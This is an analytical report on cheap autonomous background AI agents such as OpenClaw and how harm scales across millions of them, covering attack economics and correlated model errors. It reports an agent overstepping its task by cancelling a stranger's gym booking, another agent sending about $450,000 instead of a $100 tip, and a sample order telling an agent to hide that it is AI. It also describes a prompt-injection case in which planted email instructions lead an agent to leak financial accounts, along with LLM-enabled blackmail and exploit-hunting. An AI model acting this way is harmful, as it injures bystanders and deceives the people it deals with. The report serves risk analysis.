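# Cheap autonomous AI agents running in the background, and the harm when millions of them choose their own targets

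## What a background agent is, and what it means for one to choose a target

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can plan and take actions as well as write text. A background agent is an AI agent that keeps working on a schedule or in response to events, without a person starting or reading each step. With free software and low model prices, one person (the operator) can now start such an agent in a few minutes, leave it running, and let it choose which people, accounts or computers to act on. One such agent affects few people, but it is harder to say what happens when very many people each run one.

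*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, traces the idea of an autonomous agent to AutoGPT, a program that became briefly famous in March 2023. It defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps its state from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step.

### How the loop works

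OpenClaw is the best-known example. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. It is free and open source, it runs on the user's own machine, and people talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to Li and colleagues, by early March 2026 it had more stars than any other software project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the count measures interest in the project but doesn't show how many agents are running.

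A language model chosen by the operator does the planning. It usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can also run on the operator's own hardware. A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the operator's machine. When a message arrives, the Gateway sends it to the model with the agent's instructions, its notes and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a web page, reading a file or sending an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no further request.

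By default, the agent has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's regulator for information and media. It can open any file that the user can open, including stored passwords and keys. The agent starts in a working folder, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that this folder is "not a hard sandbox" and that the agent's tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator turns on isolation.

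A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's continuity depends on plain text files in that folder. One file holds operating instructions and another holds a persona, and the software loads both at the start of every session. A daily log and an optional long-term memory file record what has happened. The agent can write to its memory as well as read it, so a sentence it stores today can affect what it does next month.

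The agent described so far acts only when somebody writes to it. A scheduled wake-up lets it start without a message from anyone. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different starting interval. The scheduler waits until the agent is idle, then puts a prompt into its main conversation, much as a person would, and the loop starts. If the model finds nothing worth reporting, the run ends without a message. Each check uses a short private checklist, which the agent can rewrite during a run to leave itself instructions for the next one. An empty checklist cancels the check, but if the checklist is missing, the check still runs and "the model decides what to do", according to OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026.

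Events can start the loop too. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists web requests from other programs and new mail in a Gmail account among the triggers. If an operator has turned on the mail trigger, a stranger can start a run by sending an email. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same timed prompt in Hermes, a rival agent. Such documentation is good evidence of what the software does on a default installation, but not of how operators change the defaults or what they then ask for.

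### What it takes to set one up

To set up OpenClaw, a new operator needs a computer with Node.js (a free program for running JavaScript) and access to a model, through either an existing login to Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding assistant or a provider's key. In OpenClaw's *Getting started* guide, the operator types one command and picks "Quick start". The installer finds the login or key, tests it with a real request, saves the settings and opens a control page in the browser. It also shows the prompt "Keep OpenClaw running in the background?" If the operator answers yes, it installs the Gateway as a service that keeps running after the window is closed. The developers estimate that the whole setup takes about five minutes.

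Running an agent has only recently become this easy. OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 at the end of August 2026, and they say the work began as an attempt to simplify installation, mainly by using whatever subscriptions, keys or local models a person already had. Operators can also run agents on computers other than their own. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how a university research group starts agents on rented servers with a single command each. IMDA, however, advises operators not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially when it can run commands or use accounts.

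The software is free, so the running cost is almost entirely the model. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and every reply and tool call goes through the provider, according to OpenClaw's page on costs. Prices vary widely. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek, after a rise of more than fourfold in August 2026, charges $1.32 at peak hours for a million tokens of output from its V4-Flash model and half that off-peak, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount from Fable 5.

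These prices allow a rough estimate of the daily cost of an agent that only checks for work and finds none. Checking every half hour means 48 checks a day. According to OpenClaw's April documentation, a check uses about 100,000 tokens if it sends the whole conversation to the model, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session. The figures below are upper limits because they charge every token at the output price. Providers charge less for input, and an idle check uses mostly input.

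| Type of check | Tokens a day | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, peak price | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 96,000 to 240,000 | $0.13 to $0.32 | $4.80 to $12 |
| Whole conversation | 4.8 million | $6.34 | $240 |

At the low end, an agent can check for work regularly for less than $10 a month. The current default is more expensive because the check runs in the main conversation, and any check that leads to real work adds to the bill. Actual bills vary as widely as the table suggests. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one enthusiast's account from earlier in 2026, reports spending over $400 on Claude in one week and mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a badly configured wake-up. It also reports that a $10-a-month plan from MiniMax went "very far". An operator with a suitable computer can avoid token charges by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download,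 and pay only for electricity.

### Who picks the target

A target is the person, account, organisation or computer system that an agent acts on. Saying that an agent chooses a target need not imply that it has anything like an intention. Every tool call has blanks to fill: an address for an email, a link for a page request, a booking number for a cancellation. Target selection is when someone or something fills that blank. The value may come from the operator's message, a file, a search result, or an email from a stranger. Four levels describe how much of the choice the operator settled beforehand.

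1. The operator names the target: "Text my sister that I'm running late."
2. The operator names a class and the agent picks within it: "Ask three plumbers in town for a quote."
3. The operator gives only a goal and the agent finds whom to act on: "Get my band some gigs this summer."
4. The agent acts on someone unconnected with its task: a man wants a place in a gym class, and the agent cancels a stranger's booking.

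The levels differ in what the operator could say, before the run, about who the agent will contact. At level one the operator could name the target, and at level two the operator could describe it. At level three the operator could say only that the agent will contact whoever it finds. At level four the operator would give an answer, but would be wrong about who the agent will contact.

The gym example is real. According to TechSpot's retelling, an Australian man had asked his assistant for a morning booking. The agent, which was OpenClaw running a Claude model, found that the gym's website let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, and it tried this on the person at the head of the waiting list. It told its owner "It actually went through" and that he had moved up from fourth to third, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. The case also shows an unclear boundary in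 the scheme, because the stranger was ahead of the owner in the queue and the cancellation therefore served the task in a narrow sense. Level four has to include people whose only connection with the task is that they were in its way. Otherwise almost any victim could count as part of the job.

These levels describe how an agent's targets are chosen, which is separate from autonomy in the usual sense. Li and colleagues measure autonomy on a five-step scale, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system with no human oversight, and they put OpenClaw as high as the fourth step. An agent high on that scale can work all night without approval and still write only to addresses its operator listed, while one low on it can propose a stranger's name that a tired operator approves with a click.

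An operator can move up the levels without noticing. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to give an agent "permanent operating authority" over a programme of work by writing down its scope, its triggers, which actions need approval and when to stop and ask. One sample order, for a social media account, tells the agent never to identify itself as AI in public. The owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval and nobody checks whom a post mentions or answers. The same guide recommends starting with narrow authority and advises against orders such as "do whatever you think is best", which would amount to level three with no limits. But a standing order is only text that the model reads, and IMDA cautions that an agent may bypass or "forget" such approval rules unless other software enforces them.

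### Three routes to harm

An operator may intend the harm, and use an agent to defraud or harass people or to break into computers. The operator can have the agent find the victims too.

A careless operator wants something ordinary, and the harm is a by-product, as it was for the stranger at the gym. Carelessness can also let outsiders direct the agent. IMDA found that OpenClaw may accept instructions from any participant in a shared chat channel, and that hostile text in an email or web page can stay in the agent's memory after a restart. In the regulator's example, an outsider plants two instructions. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to copy any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that follows both leaks the accounts. The operator in this case is negligent, but a malicious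 outsider picked the target.

An agent may also keep running, or spread to other machines, with no operator in charge. It can keep running simply because its owner forgets about it. The wake-up fires whether or not anyone reads the results, and a check that finds nothing to report sends no message to remind the owner that the agent exists. A dead battery, an expired key or an unpaid bill would stop it, but an agent that runs on an open-weight model has no provider to bill the owner or cut it off. Spreading would require much more, since the agent would have to obtain new machines and install itself on them. An ordinary installation of OpenClaw is no evidence that agents do this.

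The routes matter because they respond to different remedies. Punishment may deter a fraudster, and safer defaults may help a careless owner, but neither works on an agent whose owner has forgotten it. The routes can also overlap, since an owner who is careless today may have forgotten the agent by next year.

All three concern single agents. Population-level harm comes from the number of agents and the pattern of their choices, even where each act is small. The request for three plumbers' quotes is ordinary business when one agent sends it. But if ten thousand agents in the same city send it in a week, and most of them pick the same three firms from the top of the same search page, those firms get more enquiries than they can handle, few of which people will follow up. No operator has done anything wrong, and nobody could spot the problem from a single agent's log. The agents' choices are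 correlated, meaning that they tend to coincide, because the agents share a model, instructions or information.

Several writers predicted some of this in 2024. In January, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warned that agents could give malicious groups expertise they lacked, and argued that regulators would need ways to identify the users behind them. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, published an essay that year in The Atlantic, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", in which he worried about agents that people set going and forget, and compared them to space junk. Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024) discussed the essay that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024) quotes his view that agency is a matter of degree, a set of dials that can go from 0 to 11. On the day of the podcast, Hadfield (2024),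 a professor of law and economics, raised concern about the sheer number of agents in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, a commentary whose full title describes them as "casually wreaking economic havoc". OpenClaw was first released thirteen months later.

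## Theory: how falling costs change who is worth attacking

An operator who uses an agent to steal has to find victims who bring in more than they cost to attack. Security economists worked out how the choice of victims depends on cost more than a decade before OpenClaw appeared, and their models need little change to fit agents. The models use assumed numbers to show who becomes worth attacking if an attempt gets cheaper, but the actual costs and success rates have to come from experiments.

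### Why most people never met a tailored attack

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction were harmed each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. A scalable attack, such as a phishing email that imitates a bank or a shop to collect passwords, goes to everyone in the same form. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's report on the paper, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, such as looking up a person's job and colleagues before writing to them, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

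Herley considers a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800, and assumes it broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour on each person could reach 386 people, or one for every 900,000 the spammer reaches. Revenue is the number of people reached, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average amount taken from each. Tailoring the attack raises the share who fall for it. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one. That 4.5-fold gain is far too small to make up for the lost reach, so Herley concludes that the targeted attacker must also choose victims with far more to lose than the average person.

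For that to work, a few people must hold most of the value, and an outsider must be able to see who they are. Wealth and fame meet both conditions fairly well. Herley's 2010 paper puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. The exact figure doesn't matter as long as most people are unprofitable targets. Attackers therefore reserved tailored attacks for the rich and the important.

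An industry estimate from the following year is consistent with this. The network company Cisco found that a targeted attack cost five times as much as a mass attack but brought in ten times the profit, according to Dark Reading's *Targeted attacks 10 times more profitable than mass campaigns* (2011). Criminals presumably picked those targets because they were valuable, so the estimate isn't evidence that tailoring attacks to ordinary people was profitable.

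Language models lower one number in Herley's argument, the cost of attention to each target. At DeepSeek's peak price, writing a message of 1,000 tokens costs about 0.13 cents. The $2,800 that used to buy 386 hours of labour would buy about two million individually written messages, or fewer if the model first has to read about each recipient. The cost still doubles when the number of targets doubles, so these attacks remain non-scalable in Herley's sense, but they are now cheap enough to use on people who aren't rich. They are still too expensive to replace ordinary spam. On Herley's figures, a spammer whose success rate rose 4.5 times could afford only a few thousandths of a cent more per email.

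### The cost threshold

Let *c* be the per-target cost, the amount an attacker spends on model use, labour and infrastructure for one attempt on one target. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, and *V* the amount the attacker collects if it does. The attempt is profitable on average when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *V* is greater than *c* / *p*.

At $100 an attempt and a 2% chance of success, an attack is profitable on average only if the victim is worth more than $100 / 0.02, or $5,000, to the attacker. At $1 an attempt and the same chance of success, that threshold falls to $50. How many more people become worth attacking depends on how value is spread across the population. If the number of people worth more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $50 makes 100 times as many people worth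 attacking.

An agent may also be less convincing than a skilled human. If its success rate drops to 0.5%, the threshold at $1 an attempt is $200, and the number of people worth attacking is 25 times the original. The table shows the calculation for a population in which 1,000 people are worth more than $5,000 to an attacker.

| Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Threshold | People worth attacking | Expected victims |
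|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | $5,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| $1 | 2% | $50 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| $1 | 0.5% | $200 | 25,000 | 125 |

The cheap but clumsy attacker in the bottom row approaches 25 times as many people as the expensive one and robs about six times as many. In the middle row, half of the people worth attacking would each lose less than $100, and someone who loses so little may never report it.

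The result is sensitive to the assumption of inverse proportion. If the number of people were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the amount, the same cut in the threshold would bring in 10 times as many people, not 100. *V* is the amount an attacker can extract, which may be much less than the victim owns. Herley remarks in a later paper that attacking the people on the Forbes list of the richest is not a sure way to get rich.

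### Rare victims and wasted attempts

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows what each person is worth. In practice an attacker usually finds out only by trying, and has to pay for the failures too. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this to explain why so many possible attacks never happen. One of its examples is an attack on people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Then the attack works on one person in a million. If each account holds $100, the average return is a hundredth of a cent for each person tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all break into the same accounts, and each one's average share falls by another factor of 100.

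Careless people are safe in this model because attackers cannot cheaply tell them apart from everyone else. An attacker picks the one method that pays best across the whole crowd, since looking for each person's weakest point would cost too much. Florêncio and Herley wrote before language models could do such work, but their model applies fairly directly to agents. An agent can read a social media page and find a dog's name that a simple script would miss, and it can try a different weakness on each person. As studying people individually gets cheaper, fewer people can rely on going unnoticed.

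*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the search for victims as a problem of false positives, people the attacker spends effort on but gains nothing from. If 1% of people are viable victims, attacking everyone is profitable only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the attacker needs a filter to select likely victims, and when viable victims are rare, even a slightly inaccurate filter wastes most of the attempts.

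Suppose 100 people in a population of a million would pay up if attacked. A filter picks out 90 of them but also wrongly picks 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 people, so more than 99% of the attempts are wasted. At $100 each, the attempts cost about $1 million, and each of the 90 has to yield about $11,200 for the attacker to break even. At $1 an attempt, $112 is enough. If a better filter wrongly picks only 0.1% of the others, the break-even amount falls to about $1,200 at $100 an attempt and $12 at $1. Cheaper attempts and better filtering both make it worth attacking people who would yield less, and the two effects multiply.

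However, good filters are hard to build. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) gives the example of an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts, in a population where one person in 10,000 is viable. The attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among others. Even after decades of medical research, a mammogram flags women who have cancer only about 14 times as often as women who don't. The attacker also has to build the filter from data on past victims, and there is little data when victims are rare.

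"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" (Herley, 2012) argues that scammers tell an implausible story to filter out people who are unlikely to send money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, which takes labour. Most people find a tale of corrupt officials and trapped millions in Nigeria absurd and don't answer, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. A more plausible story would attract more replies but earn less, because more of the labour would go to people who never send money. If an AI agent can carry on the correspondence for a few cents, answering half-convinced people is no longer expensive, and the theory predicts that scammers will start telling more believable stories.

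When attempts get cheaper, attackers also approach many more people who lose nothing. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people are viable victims, a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker's filter ranks a viable victim above a non-viable person 90% of the time. The attacker profits most by attacking 34% of the viable victims and 1.3% of everyone else. If attempts become ten times cheaper and the filter stays the same, the attacker profits most by attacking about 80% of the viable victims and 17% of everyone else. The number of victims grows by a factor of about 2.4, and the number of people attacked by a factor of almost eleven.

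### What language models add

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, brought language models into this literature. They observe that until then a criminal could put great effort into one valuable target or hit millions of people in the same way, but could almost never do both at once. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it. A language model can raise the profit per victim by tailoring the theft to each person. It can also lower the cost of finding flaws, which makes it worth searching software that has few users.

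Ordinary ransomware locks everyone's files and demands payment for their return, whether or not the files matter to the owner. A program that could read a victim's mail might find something the victim would pay much more to keep quiet. To test this idea, the researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's messages and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. Without being asked about affairs, the model correctly reported that one married man was having one with a colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars a person.

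Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for security flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. They doubted that this would pay, because companies with millions of users were offering an average reward of only about $500 for similar flaws.

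They judged every attack in the paper feasible but probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected that to change soon, because the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years. The models they tested were also from early 2025 and could not yet turn the flaws they found into working attacks. *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post by lucavauda from about a year later, reports that a newer model, Mythos, produced a working exploit about three times in four. lucavauda had expected attackers to move towards little-used software, but noted that one broker still offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. However, prices for the best-defended products are weak evidence about attacks on an extension with a few hundred users.

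Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, since an attacker who wastes 10% of attempts on imaginary flaws loses only 10% of the value. This is hard to reconcile with Herley's point about false positives, and with their own test, in which 35 of the 54 reports were false alarms. False alarms are expensive while a person has to check every report, but they require only a little extra model use once an agent can test its own reports, as Carlini and colleagues expect.

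### Cheaper defence, and the trouble of collecting

Defenders can buy the same models at the same prices. Carlini and colleagues suggest that models could protect users by recognising new kinds of attack, whereas existing defences mostly react to attacks that are already common. A developer could also run the $270 search before an attacker does, and one repair protects every user of the program. In the extension test, however, only one developer replied to the researchers' reports and fixed the problem. Finding the flaws was cheap, but fixing them still required somebody who cared about a program with a few hundred users. An attacker may also learn to fool the defending model, and people who trust it too much could end up less safe than before.

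Herley (2012) suggests adding decoys as another defence, such as fake accounts or people who answer scam emails to waste the scammer's time. When viable victims are already very rare, adding enough decoys to make them ten times rarer among the apparent targets can cut the number the attacker finds by a factor of more than 1,000. Agents could supply decoys at little cost. But decoys work by wasting the attacker's effort, so they do less damage when that effort costs little.

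Whether cheaper defence cancels out cheaper attack therefore depends a good deal on who adopts the defences. The people newly worth attacking in the table above are those from whom a thief could take between $50 and $5,000, and until now they have had little reason to pay for protection against tailored attacks.

Another objection is that breaking into an account does not by itself produce money. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief usually needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. According to Herley's 2014 article, a mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts, which suggests that thieves had plenty of passwords but too few mules.

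If collecting the proceeds of each successful theft costs *m*, *V* has to exceed *c* / *p* + *m*. With *m* at $200 and success at 2%, cutting the cost of an attempt from $100 to $1 lowers the threshold from $5,200 to $250. About 21 times as many people become worth attacking, compared with 100 times as many if collection were free. Even if attempts were free, attacking anyone worth less than $200 would lose money. A fixed supply of mules would also cap the number of thefts, however many accounts the agents broke into.

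Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency lets agents get around banks. Nobody can normally halt or reverse a transfer, and the addresses carry no names. Control remains possible mainly at the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and some exchanges enforce the rules badly. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because most people keep their savings in a bank and would have to go through an exchange to pay in cryptocurrency. Blackmail and scams also get around banks, because the victims send the money themselves.

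### Harm without profit

This arithmetic assumes an attacker who wants money. Florêncio and Herley exclude revenge, jealousy, curiosity and desire for fame, and Herley's 2014 article leaves non-financial attacks an open question. The threshold still applies loosely to a person with a grudge, if *V* stands for what hurting the target is worth to that person. Cheaper attempts then make weaker grudges worth acting on. The attacker has no money to collect, so the difficulty of moving it through banks and mules doesn't protect the target. The attacker also knows who the target is, so wastes nothing on false positives.

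The rule does not apply to accidents, so having little worth stealing is no protection against them. When the agent in the first section cancelled a stranger's gym booking, nobody had worked out whether the stranger was worth attacking. Marino and Juels describe an OpenClaw agent that was supposed to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent about $450,000 instead. The amount of harm from accidents depends on how many actions agents take and what share of them go wrong. Low prices still matter because they allow more people to run agents and each agent to do more.

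## Theory: how harm adds up across many agents

The total harm can be large even when only a tiny share of actions go wrong. Suppose a million agents each make 100 decisions a day that affect outsiders, and one decision in a million goes wrong. The agents then make 100 million such decisions a day and cause about 100 incidents. These figures are hypothetical, but they help show what changes when agents' mistakes are no longer independent.

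### Independent mistakes

If each decision goes wrong independently of the others, the daily number of incidents stays close to its average of 100. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about the square root of the average, or 10. About 95 days in 100 would have between 80 and 120 incidents. A population 100 times as large would cause about 10,000 incidents a day, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the harm would be greater but more predictable relative to its size. Insurers already cope with similarly steady harm from car accidents.

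At this rate, a single agent causes an incident about once in 27 years. If the agents pick targets evenly among a million people, each person also suffers an incident about once in 27 years. A day's hundred incidents make 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a victim, so two incidents hit the same person on the same day about once in 200 days.

### Shared faults and shared targets

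Now suppose half of the agents use the same model, and an update makes them 100 times as likely to go wrong. The other half still causes about 50 incidents a day, but the updated half causes about 5,000, for a total of 5,050. The developer could easily miss such a fault before release. The new error rate is one in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 decisions would show no errors about nine times in ten.

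Agents can also pick the same person. If a tenth of all choices fall on one person, that person suffers about 10 incidents a day, although the total is still 100. They are also the target of almost 10 million decisions a day that went as intended, or more than 100 a second. If each decision sends a polite email, the volume of correct emails does more damage than the few with mistakes.

| Case | Incidents a day | Incidents a day for the person hit most |
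|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, targets spread evenly | 100 | 1 |
| Faulty update, targets spread evenly | 5,050 | 2 |
| Independent mistakes, a tenth of choices on one person | 100 | 10 |
| Faulty update, a tenth of choices on one person | 5,050 | 505 |

The update raises the total because it makes agents worse. Correlation alone does not change the average number of incidents. If a shared fault caused 10,000 incidents on one day in 100 and none on the other 99, the average would still be 100 a day, but a service that can handle 120 cases a day would fail on the day they all occurred.

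Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general rule. Take *N* agents whose errors each have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because independent errors cancel. The second doesn't depend on *N*, so adding agents never removes it. Even a very small correlation matters in a large population. If the 100 million daily decisions in the example had a correlation of one in a million, the standard deviation of the daily count would rise from 10 to about 100. A small test would almost certainly miss a correlation that weak.

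### Why separate agents choose alike

Economists and computer scientists studied shared decision-making software before language models became common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is with farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

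Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can cause harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them somewhat more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement. This is because the firm that chooses second relies on the same ranking, with the same errors, as the first, whereas an independent ranking would have reassessed the remaining candidates.

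*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every decision-maker fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject one applicant in 1,000. If they always reject the same people, all three reject one in ten, and the ratio is 100. In the experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results, because the overlap depended on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task. Operators of AI agents also adapt the underlying model, through instructions, memory and tools, so two agents that share a model may not pick the same target.

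*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how alike language models choose. The researchers asked 16 models to name any example from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours and car manufacturers, and repeated each question 50 times per model. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time. The researchers then told the models that they would be rewarded only for giving a different answer from another model. Copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In their written reasoning, the models often correctly decided to pick something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to pick the same obscure thing.

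If two random answers match 58% of the time, the most popular answer must make up at least 58% of all answers. Suppose the 10,000 agents from the first section that ask plumbers for quotes all use such a model and send one enquiry each, in a city with 100 firms that can each answer 200. If the enquiries were spread evenly, each firm would get 100 and could answer them all. If the agents converge as the models did on cities and colours, at least 5,800 of them write to the same firm, which is 29 times what it can answer. Real agents would differ in location, instructions and search results, so the share writing to one firm could be much lower, or higher if they all read the same search page.

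Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model, because models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

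Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern when seven models traded an imaginary stock in 64 scenarios. Behaviour that the stock's true value didn't explain was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, this is weak evidence. The cause of the correlation is unsettled. According to a literature review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most often blame the narrow range of a model's output on post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to give answers that people prefer.

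### How much of the similarity is real

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A hard question with one tempting wrong answer misleads many models at once, even if they have nothing in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two standard collections of test results and allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the correction has a weakness, because it treats any mistake that all the models share as a sign of a difficult question. When they looked only at OpenAI's models in a second experiment, the similarity disappeared for this reason. The similarity came back when they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

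The victim receives the same 5,800 enquiries whether the agents chose the same target because of their training or because of a mistake that would tempt anyone. The cause matters for the remedy, since switching some agents to another model would reduce only the similarity that comes from the model.

Prompts also affect how similar models' outputs are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all write alike. It found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after accounting for this, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Background agents that run on the same default instructions are therefore likely to be more alike than agents whose owners wrote their own.

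Another objection is that monoculture does less harm than its critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also studies a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. These results are convincing for hiring, but they depend on the fact that once one firm hires the top candidate, the next has to choose someone else. Harmful acts have no such limit, so an agent can send an angry message to someone other agents have already targeted.

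Hedden and Raghavan also mention an advantage of monoculture that does apply to AI agents. When one algorithm makes all the decisions, a fault in it is easier to find and remove. The faulty update in the example causes 5,000 incidents a day, but the developer can end nearly all of them by withdrawing it. No single fix would prevent the 100 unrelated mistakes.

### Which harms need agents to coincide

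Losses from scattered fraud add up even when the agents' behavior isn't correlated. If 2,000 people each lose $100, they lose $200,000 between them, whether or not the agents that robbed them share a model. Correlation may even reduce the total, since attackers who all have the same idea end up sharing the same accounts, as in Florêncio and Herley's model. The total depends on the number of agents and their success rate. The one exception is when the victims use agents too. A message that fools one agent will probably fool others on the same model, so a thief can write it once and reuse it.

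Overload does require many agents to choose the same target at about the same time. As with the plumbers, each act is harmless until the target reaches its limit, and agents that choose independently among many targets rarely push one that far.

Shared information can cause such a pile-up. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence to the message, warning that many drivers would see it and might congest that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the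 average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any one agent there could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people who got the same warning split almost evenly between the roads. Claude and Gemini models moved in the same direction as the GPT model, but did not all settle on one road. Warning only some of the agents shortened the average trip. It took 65 minutes when 5 of 20 agents were warned and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everyone was. The two groups reacted in opposite ways, so their reactions partly cancelled out, as the theory of correlated errors would predict.

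False information can do the same to a market. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, agents generally brought a stock's price closer to its true value, and this worked better when more of them traded. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only AI agents were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The same agreement between agents had made prices more accurate when their information was right. The false comments were unanimous and constant, so the result shows how bad the effect can get but gives little indication of how often it would happen.

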